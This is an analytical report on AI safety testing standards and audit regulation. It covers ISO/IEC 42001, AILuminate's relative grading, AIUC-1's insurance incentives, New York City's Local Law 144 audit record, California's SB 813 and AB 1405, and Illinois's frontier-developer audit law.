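To be certified under the standard, a company must show that it has a working AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which it finds and handles risks. It must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. The standard doesn't specify which questions to ask a chatbot or how many harmful answers are too many.

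A certificate can therefore favour the company with the looser safety limit. Suppose two companies' chatbots both give harmful answers in 0.4% of attempts. The first company has decided that up to 1% is acceptable and has recorded its reasons. The second set a limit of 0.1% but released its chatbot without following its own procedure. An auditor should find fault with the second company, even though the products are equally safe. The auditor could challenge the first company's reasons for choosing 1%, but the standard gives no figure to compare it with.

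The companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in July 2025, according to Nemko Digital. It adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, such as what their auditors need to know. Accreditation bodies, which check certifiers' competence and independence, can use it to reject unqualified ones. But applicants still choose and pay their certifier, as vendors did under the Common Criteria.

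### How AILuminate turns replies into a grade

AILuminate is the only one of the eight documents that specifies every step of testing, from the questions to the grade. MLCommons, whose members include AI developers and researchers, writes its rules and runs the official test. The twelve hazards it covers are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice in areas such as medicine or law.

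MLCommons sends the system about 12,000 hidden prompts across these hazards and collects one reply to each. A group of AI models trained for the purpose marks each reply as acceptable or as a violation of MLCommons' written definitions. MLCommons then compares the system's share of violations with its reference model's share.

Suppose the reference model violates the rules in 2% of replies, or 240 times in 12,000. The published grades then work out as follows:

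| Violations in 12,000 replies | Compared with the reference model | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 12 | Below 0.1% of all replies, whatever the reference | Excellent |
| 12 to 119 | Less than half as many | Very Good |
| 120 to 360 | Half to one and a half times as many | Good |
| 361 to 720 | Up to three times as many | Fair |
| More than 720 | More than three times as many | Poor |

A chatbot with 300 violations has 1.25 times as many as the reference model's 240, so it gets "Good". If MLCommons later adopted a reference model with 120 violations, the same chatbot would have 2.5 times as many and drop to "Fair". MLCommons can therefore raise the standard as small models improve without deciding how much harm is acceptable. But a buyer who compares an old grade with a new one needs to know whether the reference model has changed.

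Relative grades also cancel out some of the graders' mistakes. If the graders miss 30% of each system's violations, they count 210 for the chatbot and 168 for the reference model, and the ratio is still 1.25. This works only if they miss the same share for each system, which Chouldechova and colleagues showed is not guaranteed.

The top grade, "Excellent", has no such protection, so it depends on extremely accurate graders as well as a safe chatbot. If the graders wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 500, they would report 24 violations by a chatbot that had made none, and it would get "Very Good" instead.

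The grades for individual hazards are less precise. With 1,000 prompts and a reference rate of 2%, "Good" means 10 to 30 violations. A chatbot with a true rate of 2.5% would average 25, but chance could easily move the count by 5 in either direction, so its grade could drop to "Fair" without the chatbot getting worse.

### A certificate tied to an insurance policy

AIUC-1's requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. AIUC revises them every quarter, so two agents certified a year apart may have met different requirements. Investment and customer fees fund AIUC's work.

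AIUC's founders say its insurance business discourages lax certification, but how much depends on the terms of the insurance. In a hypothetical case, AIUC would earn $40,000 from certifying and insuring one more agent, under a policy that pays out at most $1 million. If the agent's weaknesses raise the chance of a full claim by 3 percentage points, they add $30,000 in expected claims, so approving the agent is still profitable. The insurance discourages approval only if the weaknesses add more than 4 points. If a larger insurer backs the policy and bears most of the loss, the insurance discourages approval even less, unless that insurer supervises the testing. Harm above the $1 million limit doesn't affect whether approval is profitable.

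An insurer could still reward strict testing by charging less for agents that do well in a strict test. To set the discount, it has to know how much the test reduces claims. Suppose 2% of strictly tested agents lead to a claim each year, compared with 4% of leniently tested ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, an insurer would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

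agents in each group for a year. With 300 in each group, it would have to wait almost four years, and by then most of the agents would be running on different models.

AIUC-1 dates only from 2025, so AIUC can't have handled many insurance claims. If it insures only agents it has certified, it can't compare their claims with those from uncertified agents, although it could check whether agents that barely passed lead to more claims than those that passed easily. Many agents also run on the same few models, so a single new jailbreak could cause claims from hundreds of customers in one week. A few years with few claims wouldn't show how likely that is.

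Insurers could learn faster by asking customers for records of harmful or mistaken answers, which are much more common than claims. An agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month and goes wrong in 0.4% of them produces 40 failures a month, so an insurer could check the certifier's tests within months. Insurers probably don't yet have good enough data to reward strict testing accurately. They could get it for everyday mistakes by customer-service agents, but not for rare catastrophes.

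### Who sets a pass mark and who doesn't

Sorting the documents by what they standardize shows how few of them say which test results are good enough.

| Document | Format | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network's guidance | Lists what to record | Explains how to run a test of ability, but not which one | None |
| OpenAI's playbook | Lists what to report | Advises on setups and checks | None |
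| Frontier Model Forum's report | None | Describes options | None |
| AEF-1 | Disclosure checklist | None | None for AI systems, only conditions for evaluators |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requires records, but no shared layout for tests | Lets the company choose its tests | Only for the company's management system |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | None for AI tests | Covers audits of management, not tests of AI | Only for certifiers |
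| AIUC-1 | Specifies evidence for the auditor | Sets areas to cover, with test scenarios suited to the agent | Certificate granted or refused |
| AILuminate | Fixed | Fixed | Grades, with one absolute threshold |

Only AIUC-1 and AILuminate attach a verdict to an AI system's results. STREAM, another standard that METR staff worked on, covers what companies should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological dangers, and AI Assurance Levels describe how deeply an auditor has looked, but neither sets a pass mark.

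Any limit on test scores would be partly a guess, because nobody knows how an AI model's score on a biology test translates into the chance of an attack. Rules about records and disclosure are useful even without that knowledge. The right limit also depends on how the model is used, because a mistake that is harmless in a chatbot for writing poems could be serious in one for hospital patients.

The interests of the organizations writing the standards probably matter too. A developer that helps set a pass mark may later have to hold back its own model. The Frontier Model Forum describes deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable as part of each developer's own safety framework. An evaluator that depends on invitations has little to gain by announcing in advance what would count as failure. Ten governments would find it hard to negotiate a common limit. But buyers of chatbots and agents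 want a quick answer for a purchasing form, and MLCommons and AIUC supply one.

None of these standards dominates. Several of the largest technology companies use ISO/IEC 42001, and it has the best-established system of certifiers, but its certificate provides little information about test results. AIUC-1 could spread through the accountants who already write SOC 2 reports. AEF-1 is spreading mainly because it is used by METR, which has had access to more of the leading developers than most evaluators have.

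The strongest candidate for a common method may be the standard for AI testing that a NIST group is now drafting. NIST will hand the draft to private-sector standards bodies to develop. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) urged NIST to draw on the forum's reports, and OpenAI hopes its playbook will inform national and international standards. The government network based much of its guidance on an earlier NIST document. If these efforts succeed, the industry could converge on NIST's wording without adopting any current document in full, and developers would have written some of that wording.

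Agreement among the documents is also weaker evidence of their quality than it looks, because the same people and money connect several of the organizations that wrote them. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on METR's board, and Bak-Coleman notes that Dattani used to be METR's chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. AIUC also helps to fund AVERI, the nonprofit behind AI Assurance Levels, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. People who know one another can agree on a standard much faster than strangers, but they may also share blind spots.

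## Laws that require or regulate AI audits, and their record so far

Developers can ignore a voluntary standard, but a law can require them to buy an audit or bar unqualified auditors from selling one. Most such laws date from 2026 and have no record yet. The exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote.

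### What New York City asked for

An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for racial and gender bias. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

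The city therefore standardized part of the method without setting a pass mark. A fixed formula is easy to automate, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to do it. But the formula doesn't measure whether a tool picks good employees, so a tool that chose applicants by tossing a coin would score close to 1.0. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, quote an assurance professional who complained that the law leaves out accuracy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

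### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices posted by 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of these employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

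The others may not all have been breaking the law. An employer needs an audit only if the tool's output decides the matter, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other conclusions, and employers judge this for themselves. Two employers could use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the law required one. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

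The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors said in a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer posted an audit with two low ratios but took it down before the students began their search. The auditors' accounts suggest that selective reporting explains at least part of the pattern, though employers with fairer tools may also be more willing to get audits.

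The law gives employers a reason to hide bad results, because a rejected applicant could use them in court. If posting a bad audit adds a 5% chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit, the expected cost is $250,000. At $1,500 a day, the most the law allows for one violation, the fines for not posting would total at most $547,500 a year. Hiding the audit is then cheaper unless the chance of paying a full year of fines is above about 46%. Mandatory disclosure works in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, but in New York nobody outside the company knew which audits existed.

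Employers also left 20% of the ratios out of the posted audits because the group made up less than 2% of the data, which the rules allow. Ratios for such small groups can vary widely by chance. Among 1,000 applicants, a group of that size has at most 20 people. A fair tool that selects 30% of everyone would select six of them on average but could easily select four, for a ratio of 0.67. However, most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups, so the audits couldn't show whether the tools treated them fairly. Employers that use the same vendor's tool can pool their data to get larger samples.

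### What the auditors said

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but didn't think it worked well. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones.

Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law applies to the employer, but the company that built the tool often has the data and has no duty to share it. Auditors also found that the rules gave little guidance on which data to use. One said that they wouldn't do so themselves, but an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no records of applicants' gender and assumed that half were women.

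The auditors also disagreed about what independence meant. Some thought an auditor shouldn't advise a client on fixing its tool, while others sold both audits and advice. Two said that wider advisory work paid better than audits. Some employers had used their own staff for early audits, reasoning that another department counted as independent.

Auditors said the law had made companies write down what their tools did and had given ordinary employees a chance to question them. These changes are useful but hard to measure, and they don't tell an applicant whether a particular tool is fair.

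### What the state comptroller found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of that enforcement. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one breach, but the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

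If all 17 were real breaches, the department was catching about 6% of them, far below the 46% needed to make hiding a bad audit unprofitable in the earlier example. The department had particular trouble when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), and those employers are the most likely to have something to hide.

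The law itself is part of the problem. *Null Compliance* explains that enforcement depends on complaints, and its researchers knew of none made in the law's first months. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

Enforcement may improve. The department has committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

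### California approves auditors but requires no audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, lets auditors gain official status as an "independent verification organization". California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for getting this status and the procedures for revoking it by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts and can manage conflicts of interest, but applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law's text.

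An approved organization may take money from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Like the 2008 agreement on credit-rating fees, this rule removes the reward for a favourable verdict on one job, but the company can still choose who does its next assessment.

The law also says that no company has to hire an approved organization. The main incentive to hire one is that a court may consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, although the audit doesn't settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier versions offered developers much more legal protection. One would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later one would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either would have created strong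 demand for certificates, but developers would have had the same reason as the banks that relied on certified devices in court to prefer lenient certification.

On 24 August, two weeks before Newsom signed it, the bill lost another important provision, which would have created a state commission to write two kinds of standard. The first would have covered compliance with state law. The second, for developers that wanted to show they did more than comply, would have considered whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose and to the people it might harm. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the removal but still opposed the bill.

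After the August amendments, California will approve private verifiers, as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, but it won't set safety outcomes for them to check.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public registry. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the main duties of registered auditors:

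- They must name the standards they use and explain any claims about the accuracy of their methods.
- Their reports must describe the audit's limits, including any important evidence or access they lacked.
- They can't audit their own work, or assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months.
- Nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the client.

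The last rule covers job talks between auditors and clients, which the AEF-1 checklist leaves out. But an earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law doesn't, so an auditor who hopes to work for a client can apply the day after the audit ends.

Accountants have an exemption that lets them satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market, but those standards contain little about how to test a chatbot.

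A covered audit examines the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so a red-teaming firm that only attacks a model probably wouldn't have to register. The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. Since the registry doesn't list individual audits, a company could commission three and show customers only the best one.

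The law requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Many AI systems don't have appropriate standards yet, so auditors will have to use their own judgement until someone writes them.

### Illinois creates the demand

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires frontier AI developers to get an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the terms the Illinois legislature passed, which apply to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and give an outside auditor all the material reasonably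 necessary to check compliance.

The revenue threshold avoids New York's worst problem, which is the difficulty of detecting missing audits. A regulator can list the few developers that earn enough to be covered and notice if one has no audit, whereas New York would have to learn how thousands of employers make hiring decisions. The state's attorney general can also see the full reports, though the public gets only summaries.

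The Illinois law is less specific about audit quality. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is little agreement on how to audit a frontier developer. The developer also writes the safety plan that the auditor checks, so a developer that promises less is harder to fault, as is also true under ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, which suggests they expected to be able to comply.

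In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would go further. A federal centre would license independent verification organizations, and large frontier developers would have to engage one twice a year. The organization would judge both whether the developer's safety plan was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. The centre would see the results and could revoke licences.

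| Law or draft | Who has to buy an audit | Main rules for the auditor | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that decide their tool is covered | No financial stake in the outcome | Nothing specified |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Criteria due by January 2028 | Nothing specified |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | Registration from 2029, independence rules | Nothing specified |
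| Illinois | Large frontier developers, every year | Accepted auditing standards, conflicts listed in the report | Complying with the law and the developer's own plan |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Federal licence | Complying with the law and having an adequate plan |

Illinois's law creates demand for audits, and AB 1405 should raise the minimum quality of auditors. SB 813 does neither yet, but it could improve quality if California writes strict criteria. Local Law 144 created a little demand and barely improved quality. The states' laws could also reinforce each other, because a developer that needs an audit in Illinois could hire an organization that California has approved. If it didn't, Illinois's attorney general might reasonably ask why.

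California could create more demand through other laws. In July 2026 its legislature was considering two bills that would require companies offering companion chatbots to get yearly audits. However, the committee lists several earlier AI bills that lost their audit requirements before the final vote.

### Outside assessment in the European Union

Since 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users to get an outside audit every year (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025). These audits check whether a company complies with the act, which may involve testing its algorithms.

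The EU's AI Act relies less on outside assessors. It lets companies assess their own products for most of the uses it calls high-risk, including hiring and lending. It requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

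Two European standards bodies are writing those standards. Groves and colleagues explain that a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. This presumption gives companies a strong reason to adopt a common standard, but little reason to hire an auditor for most high-risk uses.

### The objection that state rules will conflict

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed SB 813, arguing that it would add to a "growing patchwork" of state rules. Ohio was considering its own scheme for independent verification organizations, and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme. A developer that operates in every state could face several official lists of best practices, some incompatible. The Business Software Alliance wanted California to rely on international standards instead, and noted that one international committee had already published more than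 20 AI standards.

The bill's supporters, including its sponsor, Fathom, wanted standards that could change as quickly as the technology. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect, so a permanent commission should write and update them. The commission was a good solution, but it is no longer in the bill. The bill still instructs the agency to match existing standards "to the extent practicable" and to accept audits companies have already done to meet similar requirements. This should reduce duplication, but the agency decides what is practicable.

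So far the states have little to disagree about, because none has set a pass mark for an AI system. They are more likely to conflict over testing methods. If California approved only auditors that used one set of tests and Ohio approved only auditors that used another, developers might have to pay for both, though the second set might find faults that the first missed.

In opposing AB 1405, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards. TechNet and the Chamber then objected to the commission that would have written some. The Chamber reasonably worried that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise in fields from healthcare to cybersecurity. But without the commission, California has to wait for national or international bodies to write standards, and companies can keep arguing in the meantime that it is too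 early to require audits.

A stronger objection to the approval scheme, from the Business Software Alliance, is that SB 813 doesn't require applicants to have audited an AI system, to hold any recognized accreditation or to have had their methods independently validated. The agency could add such requirements when it writes the criteria. If it doesn't, official approval could make a weak auditor look trustworthy.

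### Whether accreditation would make audits better

For *Going pro?*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know the field well. Nearly all of them thought that some form of accreditation or certification would help, because it would make it easier for clients to recognize competent auditors. They disagreed about who should run it, and many suggested their own organization.

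Interviewees also gave reasons to doubt that certifying auditors would do much good. One said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which are which. Experienced auditors may not bother to get certified, so a certificate could suggest that its holder is a beginner. Skills also go out of date. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. Someone who qualified on chatbots might know little about testing an agent that uses a company's payment system.

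Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for different specialities, which would help with this problem. But the interviews only record opinions in the industry and don't show whether accredited auditors find more faults. California could find out by testing applicants on AI systems with planted faults.

Official approval can also mislead the public. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of people wrongly believed that AI tools had to be certified before going on sale. California's agency must publish a notice that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers are likely to read it.

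Inspections seem to have made American financial auditors stricter, but AB 1405 doesn't require routine inspections. It only lets the state investigate after somebody reports misconduct. New York also relied on complaints and received very few. A company that has paid for a lenient audit has no reason to complain about it, and its customers may never see the report. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to report a bad audit, and AB 1405 forbids auditors from punishing them for it.
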